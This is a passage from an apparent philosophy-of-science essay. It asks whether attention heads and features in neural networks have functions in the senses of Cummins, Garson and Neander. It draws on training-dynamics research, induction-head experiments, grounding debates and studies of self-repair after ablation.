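Garson first answered that the rocks aren't a population. Members of a population, he said, affect one another's chances of surviving, reproducing or persisting, whereas a rock on a beach erodes at the same rate whatever happens to the others. Neander pointed out that waves make rocks in a pile rub together, and that the harder ones wear down the softer. Garson then added that each member must interact with many others, not only its neighbours. In reply, Peter Schulte gave the example of rocks smashing into one another as they roll down a mountain, and Conley gave the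 example of rocks left in a rock tumbler.

Garson now concedes that his earlier answers didn't exclude these cases. To exclude them, Schulte had proposed requiring that the members of a population compete. If two hungry mice run for the same pellet, the faster one helps itself and harms the other by getting there first. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one gains nothing and wears down a little itself.

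Garson accepts the basic idea but changes it in two ways. First, he thinks competitors need a limited resource to compete over. An animal that fouls a pool as it drinks may harm the others while helping itself, but it isn't competing with them. Second, he counts cooperation as well as competition, because animals can also help each other to reach a resource. In the revised theory, a population is a collection of individuals of the same type that, by using some common resource, make it easier or harder for one another to use it.

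The revised definition excludes the rock tumbler, but perhaps not every collection of rocks. Suppose that the rocks in a stream wear away unless they lodge in one of a few sheltered cracks, and that a rock in a crack keeps other rocks out. Flat rocks outlast the rest because they fit into the cracks and take up the limited shelter, so the definition seems to give flatness a function. Garson could reply that a rock doesn't *use* a crack, but he would then have to explain what using something involves without assuming that the user has parts with functions.

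The words "of the same type" also cause a problem. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* considers competition between organisms of different species. It argues that the clause Garson relies on to handle such cases fails, and that one reading of the clause is arbitrary. Typicality theorists have a similar problem with attention heads.

Pierrick Bourrat asks why this matters, since we could say that rocks have functions and treat them as an uninteresting case. Garson replies that a definition of function should cover roughly the things biologists say have functions, just as a definition of water should cover roughly what chemists call water. A rock that contains no valuable minerals may disappoint a prospector, but that doesn't mean something has gone wrong with it.

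### Finding functions without evolutionary evidence

A well-known objection to the account is also based on how biologists use the word "function". In the early seventeenth century, long before the theory of natural selection, William Harvey worked out what the heart does. The experimenters who removed the thymus from newborn animals didn't need evidence about evolution either.

In "Function Without Purpose" (1994), Ron Amundson and George Lauder argued that anatomists routinely attribute functions in Cummins's sense, and are right to, because it is extremely hard to show what a trait was selected for. A researcher would need to know how the trait varied among ancestors, whether offspring inherited the differences, and how the differences affected reproduction, and fossils seldom preserve much of this.

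Harvey and the thymus show how people discover functions, not what functions are. People could recognise water for thousands of years before they knew that it was H₂O. Millikan and Garson offer the selection-history account as a definition like "water is H₂O", so the objection barely weakens their account. It is a bigger problem for Neander's 1991 article, which was about what modern biologists mean by "function". She can set Harvey aside because he wasn't a modern biologist, but she can't set aside Amundson and Lauder's anatomists for that reason.

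Removing an organ can provide indirect evidence of selection. If newborn animals grow badly without a thymus, ancestors with a defective one probably left fewer young. But this assumes that the thymus did the same work in those ancestors, which the experiment can't establish.

Neander's stronger reply is that biologists need history to make sense of malfunction. An experimenter who removes a thymus learns what changes without it. Suppose she then finds an animal whose thymus makes no lymphocytes, and says that something is wrong with the thymus. She needs a standard that it fails to meet, and a list of what it can currently do won't provide one. Neander separates the proper sense of "function", which sets such a standard, from a minimal sense, which covers whatever activities a part's structure makes possible. In the minimal sense, a crushed kneecap (Garson's example) has changed but hasn't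 malfunctioned.

Garson concludes that, in nature, only selection can supply the missing standard. This doesn't follow from the need for a standard, because typicality theorists offer one too. Godfrey-Smith thinks that even Cummins's account can provide one. He suggests that a part malfunctions if it can't do what other parts of its kind do to give the larger system its capacity. But comparing a part with others of its kind requires a reference class, which Cummins's own definition doesn't need.

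### Two questions

Godfrey-Smith thinks Wright and Cummins were both right, because "why is it there?" and "how does it work?" are different questions. Suppose a biologist says that the function of myelin, the sheath around some nerve fibres, is to let signals travel efficiently over long distances. She may be explaining why the myelin is there or how the brain manages some complex task, and both explanations can be true.

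An effect can also be a function in Cummins's sense and a malfunction in Wright's. A stretch of DNA may exist because it kept cell division under control. If it mutates and a tumour grows, a researcher can explain the tumour partly by what the mutated stretch contributes to it.

Philip Kitcher wanted a single notion of function based on design, and he counted both people and natural selection as sources of design. On his view, a part of a designed system can have a function even if that particular part was neither designed nor selected. He imagines a screw that falls into a machine and happens to complete a connection that the designer had overlooked. The machine won't work without the connection, so Kitcher says the screw's function is to make it.

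Godfrey-Smith objects to Kitcher's view with a case from the biologist Richard Levins. Fruit flies develop faster in the heat and end up smaller, as an unavoidable result of their chemistry, and small flies dry out more easily. In a Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid and the cool ones dry, so the flies grow larger in the dry places, where size helps them most. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, so the flies there grow small where they would benefit from being large. Kitcher's view implies that the chemistry has the function of adjusting size in the Middle Eastern flies. Godfrey-Smith thinks this mistakes good luck for adaptation. The chemistry affects size in both populations, so it has a Cummins function in both. It has no Wright function of adjusting size in either, because its effect on size is not why the flies have it. He concludes that philosophers should keep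 the two kinds of function separate, as science does.

The name-copying head that happens to improve a few sums may be in the same position as the flies' chemistry. Its help with sums is a Wright function only if that help is part of the reason the head is there.

Garson, in *How to be a function pluralist*, argues that there are several notions of function within each discipline. He rejects the division in which evolutionary biologists talk about selection and neuroscientists about causal roles. A neuroscientist might use the minimal sense while tracing a signal from cell to cell, and then the proper sense when she calls one of the cells defective. Knowing someone's field therefore isn't enough to tell which kind of function they mean. A better test is whether the part would still have that function if it broke.

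## Does training select components for what they do?

Under the selection-history account, an attention head can have a function only if gradient descent is a kind of selection. Attention heads are not bred, and a single update to a single weight looks quite unlike natural selection.

### One step of gradient descent

Suppose a weight in the name-copying head is 0.30. For each batch of texts, the training program calculates the weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight rose slightly. A gradient of −2 means raising the weight slightly would lower the loss. In the simplest form of gradient descent, the program multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight goes from 0.30 to 0.32.

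Striped and plain zebras can live side by side, so natural selection acts on differences between real animals. A network weight has only one value at a time. If that value is 0.30, the training program calculates how the loss would differ if it were slightly higher or lower, without trying out those alternatives. The program then chooses an adjusted value because it should lower the loss on the current batch, and the next step starts from that value.

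A weight inside a head can affect the loss only through the head's output, so its gradient depends on both how the output responds to the weight and how the loss responds to the output. An effect that makes no difference to the loss can't change the weight. Selection theorists can use this to separate functions from accidental effects. If the head's jump in activation on legal contracts never changed the loss during training, it doesn't help explain why the head is there.

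The head's accidental help with arithmetic is harder to dismiss, because getting a few sums right does lower the loss. The gradient for a batch is an average over its texts, so each text can contribute a little to the change in a weight. Whether the help with sums is a function depends on which texts shaped the head during training, and we can't tell that from the finished weights. If only texts with repeated names made a meaningful contribution, the help is a by-product. If the sums contributed too, then helping with them is a small part of why the head is the way it is, and a selection theorist should probably count it as a minor function.

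### Dividing up the fall in loss

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, devised a way to divide the fall in loss among a network's weights, which they call Loss Change Allocation. At each training step *t*, weight *i* receives

*A*(*t*, *i*) = *g*(*t*, *i*) × [*w*(*t* + 1, *i*) − *w*(*t*, *i*)]

where *w* is the weight's value and *g* is its gradient. The program that trains the network uses the gradient on one batch, but here *g* is the gradient on the whole training set. A negative result means that the weight's movement lowered the loss, or "helped", and a positive result means that it "hurt". Adding up the results over all the steps gives the weight's history, and adding up the histories of all the weights in a head gives the head's. If the steps are small enough, the results for the whole network add up to the total change in loss.

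One can also add up the results over part of training, as *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) does for translation models. This would suit philosophers who think only recent selection determines function.

The measure shows whether a weight's movement helped, but not why the weight moved. Lan and colleagues calculated separate results for each class of image, and a researcher could calculate one for texts with names and another for sums. But both calculations would use the same movement. Suppose a weight rises by 0.02 entirely because of the texts with names, and the gradient on sums is −0.1. The weight gets a credit of 0.002 for sums, even though the sums had no part in moving it. In Sober's terms, this was selection *of* something that helps with sums, but not selection *for* helping with them. To tell the two apart, a researcher would also have to work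 out which texts caused the movement.

### Two weights with the same history

A network with two weights shows a deeper limit. It multiplies each of its two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Both inputs are always 1, the correct output is always 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Both weights start at 0.

| Each weight | Output | Loss | Gradient for each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
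| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two gradients are always equal, so the weights rise together and stop at 0.5. The average gradient along the way is −0.5 and each weight moves by 0.5, so each gets credit for lowering the loss by 0.25, half of the total fall of 0.5.

If the network made the whole change in one step and we used only the starting gradient of −1 instead of the average, each weight would get credit for 0.5, which adds up to twice the real fall in loss. Lan and colleagues found much larger errors in real networks. In one image classifier, using only the starting gradient overstated the fall by nearly 1,200%. They reduced that network's error to less than 0.1% by combining the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step, and dividing the step further where necessary.

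Even exact credits don't determine which input either weight was selected for tracking. Both inputs were 1 on every example, so whenever one was useful, the other was too. The wiring partly answers the question, because a weight's gradient is proportional to the input it reads. If the first input had always been 0, the first weight would never have moved, so we can say that this weight grew because of the input it reads.

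But the number could stand for several things. Suppose the first input comes from a unit that responds to ears and the second from a unit that responds to whiskers, and every training picture shows a cat with both. The first weight might have been selected for tracking ears, whiskers or cats. Or it might track nothing and may just supply the constant 0.5, since an input that never changes carries no information. Gradient descent depends only on the number that reaches the weight, so changing what produced that number would make no difference, just as colour makes no difference to Sober's toy.

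If we later show the network a picture with ears but no whiskers, it outputs 0.5. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the weights are for, and no training example helps answer that. A selection history can distinguish between two properties only if one occurred without the other at some point, or if the selection process was sensitive to only one of them.

A weight's credit can also differ from its contribution. If the first weight started at 0.5 and the second at 0, training would raise both by 0.25. The first would end at 0.75 and supply three quarters of the output, but it would get only half the credit, because most of its value was there before training.

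### Weights and layers that moved the wrong way

Lan and colleagues applied their measure to small networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs. In an average training step, only 50% to 58% of the weights that affected the loss moved in a direction that reduced it, depending on the network and the training method. Most individual weights helped in about half the steps and hurt in the rest, so no group of weights was reliably helpful. In one network for photographs, the average weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps. A weight can move the wrong way because one batch represents the whole training set poorly, because a step is too large, or because of momentum, a common technique that carries earlier movements forward.

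More surprisingly, in ten training runs of a 20-layer ResNet, the first and last layers raised the loss on balance over the whole run, while every other layer lowered it. Freezing the first layer at its random starting weights made the neighbouring layers lower the loss less, and the network did no better overall. Freezing the last layer, however, lowered the final loss.

They suspected that the last layer was reacting too late to changes in the others. Their standard amount of momentum makes each movement depend on information that is nine steps old on average. When they reduced this delay for the last layer alone, that layer went from hurting to helping, and the layers next to it eventually began to hurt. In two networks that classified digits, however, every layer helped.

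ResNet's last layer turns the network's internal activations into scores for each kind of object, so it has a function in Cummins's sense. But the changes to its weights during training did more harm than good, so they can't explain why it has that function. The measure behind this result tracks only the effects of changes, and a part can be useful without having improved.

The credits also miss weights that training actively keeps in place. If AdamW's weight decay lowers a useful weight by 0.001 and the rest of the update raises it by 0.001, the weight doesn't move and gets no credit. A useless weight isn't pushed back up, so it gradually shrinks to zero. This difference in which weights survive is close to what Garson means by differential retention.

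### Can there be selection with only one network?

Selection usually means that some members of a group do better than others, but a training run has only one network. Garson's theory requires a population whose members use a common resource, though they don't have to reproduce. The attention heads in a layer might qualify, with the remaining error as their resource. The two weights already compete for it. If we freeze the first at 0, the second rises to 1 and accounts for the whole 0.5 fall in loss. When both can change, each leaves less error for the other to correct.

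This doesn't fit Garson's main example perfectly, because a synapse that loses the competition disappears, whereas a head that loses stays in the network and may come to do something else. A defender could say that training retains ways of behaving, just as a baby who learns which cry works retains that cry.

A more radical reply is that selection doesn't need a population. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, sets three conditions for this kind of selection. The features of a system must vary over time, some of its states must last longer than others, and each state must last about as long as the states shortly before it. He illustrates this with a single lock, which never reproduces, that has 23 lettered wheels and a target phrase. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce the phrase. If each correct letter stays in place once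 it appears, it takes about ten minutes.

Arthur thinks neural networks meet his conditions. When the loss is high, gradients tend to be large and the weights change quickly. Gradients are small near the best values, so good states last longer. A small learning rate ensures that each state resembles the one before. But he includes the example "mostly to stimulate ideas".

Arthur's conditions are too easy to meet to give parts functions. He defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state last longer. A dead neuron has gradients of zero, so its incoming weights stay the same unless something else shrinks them, and it seems dying could therefore be an adaptation. Networks can also spend a long time in a mediocre state where the gradients are small. On a selection-history theory, a part has a function only if it lasted because it did something useful, and lasting alone doesn't show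 that.

### Does it matter that the changes are directed?

Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and selection then acts on the results. A weight update goes in a helpful direction from the start, so one could argue that training designs a network more than it selects one. Arthur accepts that the gradient biases the variation, but thinks counting biased searches as selection "seems to do little harm", and compares them with selective breeding.

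The bias is also weak. The results of Lan and colleagues suggest that any single change to a weight is only slightly more likely to help than to hurt. The improvement comes from the sum of a great many of these changes.

The objection identifies a real difference in timing. When the weight was 0.30, the gradient indicated how a slightly higher value *would* affect the loss. The value 0.32 hadn't yet done anything, and the selection-history account is about what parts did. But the next step starts from 0.32. If the higher value makes the loss worse, the gradient changes sign and the weight is pushed back down. A weight that still has roughly the same value thousands of steps later has kept it through many such corrections because of the effects it had at that value. The directed change explains how the value first appeared, but Garson's account requires only an explanation of why it stayed,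 which the later corrections provide.

### From weights to heads and features

It is reasonable to say that training shaped an attention head for some of its effects, because the weights inside the head change according to how its output affects the loss. This is true even though gradient descent adjusts individual weights without treating heads or circuits as units. Evolution works similarly, in that animals pass on genes rather than hearts, but genes for good hearts spread because of what those hearts did.

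This reply works less well for feature directions. A head has its own weights, but many directions share the same neurons. If a weight increases because the change helps with both commas and medical terms, it isn't obvious how to divide the change between the two directions. One can calculate how the loss responds to activation along a direction, but that doesn't separate the direction's training history from that of the others.

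Training can also target a circuit directly. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes extra training that concentrates the circuit behind a behaviour, and tests it on GPT-2's sentences about Mary and John. After the extra training, swapping the signal carried by the S-inhibition heads changed the answer as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts in 93% of cases, compared with 64.5% in the original model. The size of the circuit may account for some of this difference. Still, if engineers train a network to put a job in particular heads, it is much more natural to say that training selected those heads for the job.

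Engineers also select whole networks. They may train several versions and keep the best, or return to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there. This process involves a real population and copying. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) shows that selection among models favours those that lose less from missing useful distinctions, if the models inherit features, vary and compete in certain ways.

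However, choosing a checkpoint copies everything in it, including its lucky accidents. Natural selection also acts on whole animals, but over many generations, sexual reproduction combines the same kind of heart with different lungs and legs, so selection can respond to the heart's own effects. Checkpoints don't normally exchange attention heads. Choosing one checkpoint out of ten also provides at most 3.3 bits of information, which is too little to explain what each of 144 heads is for.

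### Interfering with training

A claim that training selected a component *for* an effect implies something about what would have happened otherwise, but a record of training shows only what did happen. Some researchers have tested such claims by changing the training. Most of their work concerns induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction head finds the earlier "Harry" and copies the word that came after it. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records the preceding word at each position.

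In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied how these heads form in networks with two layers of attention heads and no other layers. Each example showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random from one example to the next, so the network could succeed only by looking back. For a long time the networks gave one of the two labels they had just seen and were right only half the time. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

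Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads. In the finished network, ablating the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and ablating any other one made almost no difference. Keeping only Head 3 gave about 98% accuracy. Singh and colleagues then retrained the network from the same starting weights, once for each second-layer head, with only that head switched on throughout. Every head learned to solve the task alone, though more slowly than the eight together. Head 3 was the fastest, and the researchers suggest that the heads may be racing to lower the loss.

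This supports the idea that heads compete for the remaining error. Any of the eight heads could have done Head 3's work. Training can explain why the network has strong induction heads, but the head start from the random starting weights explains much of why Head 3 was the strongest. A selection-history theorist can accept this, since Head 3 would still have lasted because of what it did. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network, yet it was the third slowest alone. Singh and colleagues think the presence of Head 3 may have helped it. The heads may therefore cooperate as well as compete, which Garson's revised theory allows.

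They also asked why the improvement was so sudden. An induction circuit seems useless until all its parts work, so it is hard to see how training could select any one part. A simple calculation shows how it can. Suppose the output is the product of three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. If all three are 0.1, the gradient for *a* is about −0.01. If *b* and *c* are already 1 and *a* is still 0.1, the gradient is −0.9, about 90 times as large. Each part's gradient is small at first but grows as the other parts improve, so the loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops quickly.

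To find the real parts, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They fixed some of the network's activations from the start of training, as if that part were already learned, and watched how the rest developed. The loss still dropped suddenly when they supplied perfect attention to the previous position, but it fell smoothly when they supplied the whole process of finding the right character, so that the network had to learn only to copy the label. They concluded that three parts develop together: one records what came before, another matches the repeated character, and the third copies the label.

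Training on more kinds of character delayed the matching part but not the copying part, and training on more labels did the opposite. Each part therefore developed in response to the aspect of the task it deals with, which is good evidence about what training selected it for. The ordinary loss curve showed only a later drop in both cases. These were small networks doing an artificial task, so the three parts may not develop in the same way in large language models.

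A more direct test is to remove the reward for an effect and see whether the component still forms. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes language models trained with some words left out of the loss to suppress induction throughout training. The paper also reports that Wang and Murfet could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction in a model with 3 million parameters by changing how much weight some words had in training. This comes close to repainting the balls in Sober's toy. If induction heads don't form when continuing a pattern no longer lowers the loss, then they normally form partly because continuing a pattern lowers the loss.

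A component can also be harmful for part of its history. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked fixed groups of heads through the training of language models with 160 million weights. In one model, a group that at first harmed performance later became useful. Its later usefulness can't explain why the heads survived while they were harmful, but it may explain why they stayed afterwards. A selection theorist therefore has to say which stretch of training gives a head its function.

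### Selected for tracking the text or the world?

If training selected an attention head because it copies names, the head's function is to copy names, which is an operation on text. But when researchers say that a feature direction represents fire, it matters on the selection-history account whether training kept the direction because it tracks fires or because it tracks how people use the word "fire". The two mostly go together in the training data.

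Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models have internal states that are about the world. In a later post on the paper, they set out two requirements for such states. The first is that the state carries information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes. They think text can supply this information because, for example, the people who wrote about fires had seen fires. The second requirement, which is the controversial one, is that the system has been through a process that selected the state because carrying this information helped the system persist or reproduce.

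Many critics object that training only asks a model to predict the next word, a challenge that *does chatgpt have a mind?* (2024) sets out to refute. Dalla Riva makes the question more exact. Let *W* be the state of the world, *C* the text so far, *Y* the next word and *X* the model's internal code for the state of the world. The lowest loss a model could reach with that code is

*H*(*Y* | *C*, *W*) + *I*(*Y*; *W* | *C*, *X*)

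The first term is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the state of the world. The second is the extra loss from giving the same code to states that make different text likely. Suppose a fire is equally likely to be burning or out, and that in one text out of a hundred this decides which of two words comes next. Knowing whether the fire is burning would reduce the loss by one bit in that text, so ignoring the difference adds an average of 0.01 bits per text. If the difference never affected the text, ignoring it would add nothing to the loss.

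Training on prediction therefore rewards a model for tracking the world exactly to the extent that the world is reflected in the training text. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that real training always reaches this ideal, and he predicts that pressure towards simpler models will tend to remove the distinctions that improve prediction least. But we can't use his theorem to determine what a state is for, because a code that separates burning fires from dead ones also separates the texts people write about them.

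We can tell more clearly which of two correlated things mattered to selection by imagining a change to only one of them. If pellets that look exactly like flies had replaced the flies in a pond, the frogs' eyes would have responded as before, but the frogs would have starved and their fly detectors would not have spread. Selection therefore depended on the flies themselves. For a language model, if the world had been different but the training text had somehow been the same, every gradient would have been the same too. This supports *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), which argues that the probability of each word, given the words before it, drives the updates in text prediction.

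Board games are a possible exception. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively than the rest of their argument, that a model trained to predict legal moves may develop states whose function is to track the board. Unlike almost all text about fires, a full list of moves determines the situation it describes, so the position of the pieces can't change while the text stays the same.

Their main argument is about fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* agrees that this changes what training selects for, since raters can reject an answer *because* it is false. *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly argues that fine-tuning can select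 internal states for contributing to truthful answers, which makes truth part of the standard for judging those states.

Others think this goes too far. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that models trained only on text represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe. The objection is strongest when raters all share a false belief. Training then rewards the false answer, and a different fact wouldn't have changed the rating unless somebody noticed. But if raters look the answer up, a different fact would have led to a different rating, so the fact affects what training keeps. Whether fine-tuning selects for truth or for agreement with raters may therefore depend on the question and on how carefully they check.

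Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (dated 2023, published 2026), grants that training involves genuine selection, but thinks it selects for adequate language. A frog that fails to track flies goes hungry, so it bears the consequences of its own mistakes. A language model's connection to the world comes from its raters, whose judgements reach it only as a score. He imagines settlers taking an Earth-trained model to Mars, where it still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. He thinks this shows that the model tracks text about a world and not the world around it.

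The Mars example doesn't prove this. A frog in a room full of pellets also keeps striking at them, and the selection-history account treats this as an error by a detector whose function is to find flies. The model could likewise have states whose function is to track conditions on Earth, and these states could fail on Mars. A borrowed standard doesn't rule out a function either. Breeders choose sheepdogs for the farmer's benefit, and the dogs still have traits that exist because they help with herding. Cojocariu could reply that a dog is already in contact with sheep, whereas a language model only has text.

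That reply would not apply to robots trained by acting. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when recent models learn from images, language and records of movement, training keeps some of their internal states because those states help a robot achieve a result in the world. If training kept a state because it helped the robot hold a cup, then the cup affected the selection without a rater's belief in between. Cojocariu could still object that nothing is at stake for the robot if it drops the cup. But on Garson's account, a part's function depends only on why the part was retained, so a synapse can have a function without caring about anything.

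## Does a component keep its function when it is ablated or damaged?

If a component's function comes from a history of selection, later damage can't remove it. On the other two accounts, damage can matter, and how much depends on why the component stopped contributing. An attention head may stop contributing because an experimenter intercepts its output, someone has deleted its weights, its weights have degraded, or the text contains nothing for it to act on.

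### Prevented, missing, damaged or idle

The philosophers behind the three accounts were writing about organisms, so these verdicts come from applying their definitions to a name-copying head.

| What happens to the head | Causal role | Typicality | Selection history |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experimenter replaces its output for one run | Keeps its capacity but plays no part in this run | Wrong circumstances | Prevented from working, but not malfunctioning |
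| Somebody deletes its weights for good | No capacity, so no function | Absent, or malfunctioning if the empty slot still counts as a head | Absent, or malfunctioning if the empty slot still counts as a head |
| Compression or other damage degrades its weights | A weaker capacity | Malfunctioning if it can't contribute adequately and similar heads can | Malfunctioning if it can't do what training kept it for |
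| It receives inputs unlike the training data | No function in handling those inputs, if it can't help with them | Usually wrong circumstances | Wrong circumstances, though its output may be an error |

An ablated head still has its weights and usually still computes its normal output, which the experimenter's code then discards. Similarly, a surgeon who clamps the artery leaving a healthy heart stops the blood without harming the heart. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, quotes Neander's rule that a part malfunctions when it cannot do what it was selected for. The ablated head can still copy names, so by this rule it isn't malfunctioning.

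Rubner's definition takes more care to apply, because an ablated head contributes nothing even to a sentence full of names. But Rubner allows circumstances to lie inside the organism, so the right circumstances can include later components receiving the head's output. On this reading, the ablated head keeps its function, as a stomach does while a person is fasting.

Permanently deleting a head can have the same effect as ablating it. If the network's weights no longer change, a head with all its weights set to zero outputs 0 on every run, just as it would if an experimenter zero-ablated it each time, though the experimenter can stop ablating. After deletion, we have to decide whether the head still exists. A patient who has had a kidney removed is missing a kidney rather than having a malfunctioning one, and it seems natural to say that the circuit is likewise missing a head. But someone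 who identifies heads by their place in the architecture could say that the head is still there and can't perform its function.

Compression often means storing each weight with fewer digits, which usually makes a component slightly less accurate. Barandiaran distinguishes three ways for a part to fall short. A subfunctional part works in the right direction but too weakly. An example would be a damaged head that raises the right name's score by 0.5 points instead of 3. A malfunctional part works in the wrong direction or at random, as the head would if it raised the wrong name's score. A nonfunctional part has no effect. These distinctions are useful for networks even without Barandiaran's own theory, which bases the standards on what an organism needs to stay alive. He thinks artefacts get their functions from the people who design, use and repair them.

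Harmful fine-tuning is training as well as damage. Suppose engineers fine-tune a model on stories, rewarding the wrong name, and the head learns to copy "John" instead of "Mary". A disk error then happens to give another copy of the model the same weights. On Cummins's account, the two heads must have the same functions. On the selection-history account, the head changed by the disk error is malfunctioning, but the fine-tuned head is doing what its latest training rewarded. If only recent selection counts, the fine-tuned head has a new function, even if the results harm users.

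An intact head may also fail because the input is strange, for example by copying the wrong name when a user writes in an invented alphabet. On the selection-history account, this can be an error without being a malfunction, as when a healthy frog strikes at a pellet. On Rubner's account, the answer depends on how we define the circumstances. If the circumstances are texts in the invented alphabet, and no head helps there by copying, copying isn't a function in those circumstances, so the head can't be failing at it. If the circumstances are all texts that contain names, the head contributes to most of them, and one failure doesn't show that it is unable to copy.

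### How networks compensate for a missing head

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has three main name movers and eight backup heads that compensate when the name movers are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intact model scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one, and that ablating all three name movers changes this gap by only 0.28. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

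In the intact model, a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless head. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each head twice, with and without the name movers working, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are gone. Given a known backup and another head chosen at random, this method ranked the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. So the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to any disturbance of similar size.

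McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla. They resample-ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport a certain person plays. They measured how much each layer's output directly added to the score of the model's preferred word, and how far that score fell when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

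The researchers traced this to changes in later layers. In one example, when they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed much more. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, also lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the word was ablated. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

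Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several families of models, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, it could range from almost none on one word to so much on another that the model did better without the head.

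Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from other heads or neurons. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before the model converts it into scores. Ablating a head tends to make the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components contribute more to the scores. Suppose the correct word's score is 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the smaller divisor raises what remains by 2%. The other 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the score falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of the self-repair they measured. On Cummins's account, LayerNorm has the function of backing up attention heads, relative to the network's capacity to withstand ablation, though it would be odd to call it a backup.

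Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly like releasing a brake. They studied four models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the gap between the scores for the right and wrong verdicts. The researchers reduced these neurons' signal in steps and measured what later components contributed each time. A spare part that switches on would do nothing until the signal fell far enough, and then its contribution would jump. Most of the components they examined instead followed a straight line:

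contribution = *a* + *g* × *λ*

Here *λ* is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for a fully reversed signal. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope *g* reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights, because they contribute more as the main signal falls. Of the ten heads they tested in the indirect-object circuit, seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

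This is compatible with some backups being dormant. A head with *a* = 0.5 and *g* = −0.5 contributes nothing when *λ* is 1 and 0.5 when *λ* is 0, without ever switching on. But the evidence comes from only two tasks, and the response levelled off once the researchers pushed the signal beyond full reversal. LayerNorm also accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in the true-or-false task, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The method may explain the difference, because replacing a neuron's value with its value from the opposite statement doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

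If other components make up for a missing head, it isn't obvious that anything is still wrong. Barandiaran quotes the philosopher Wayne Christensen, who thinks dysfunction belongs to the whole pattern of dependencies in an organism, so it goes away if an artificial heart takes over the pumping. Schwartz would disagree, since he counts damaged liver cells as malfunctioning even when the rest of the liver makes up for them. Their disagreement matters less if we assess the network and its components separately, because a network can name the indirect object correctly while one of its heads is unable to copy names.

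### Silenced and injured brains

Neuroscientists have to consider how long a part has been disabled. Hu and colleagues compare self-repair to the way zebra finches recover their song after permanent damage to a brain region that seemed essential when experimenters suddenly silenced it. Sudden silencing makes the region look more important than it is, whereas self-repair usually makes a head look less important than it is in the intact network.

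The birds recover over time, but a network with fixed weights can't. Any compensation happens during the same run as the ablation, so if somebody deletes a head, the network compensates no better on the thousandth run than on the first. If engineers continued training after the deletion, the remaining heads could change, and the network could recover in a way more like the birds.

An experiment on mice is closer to the case of the backup heads. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, the activity of neurons on both sides of its motor cortex predicts the movement. Hu and colleagues describe how Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side and found that its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. Each side could apparently restore the other, and the experimenters needed both tests to discover this.

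### Dividing the credit between two heads

Suppose two heads, A and B, affect a model's score on some task as follows:

| Heads working | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 3.0 |
| B only | 2.8 |
| A only | 3.0 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

Removing head A alone lowers performance by 0.2 and removing head B alone has no effect, but removing both lowers it by 2.5. If we credited each head only with the drop from removing it alone, 2.3 of the 2.5 would be credited to neither head.

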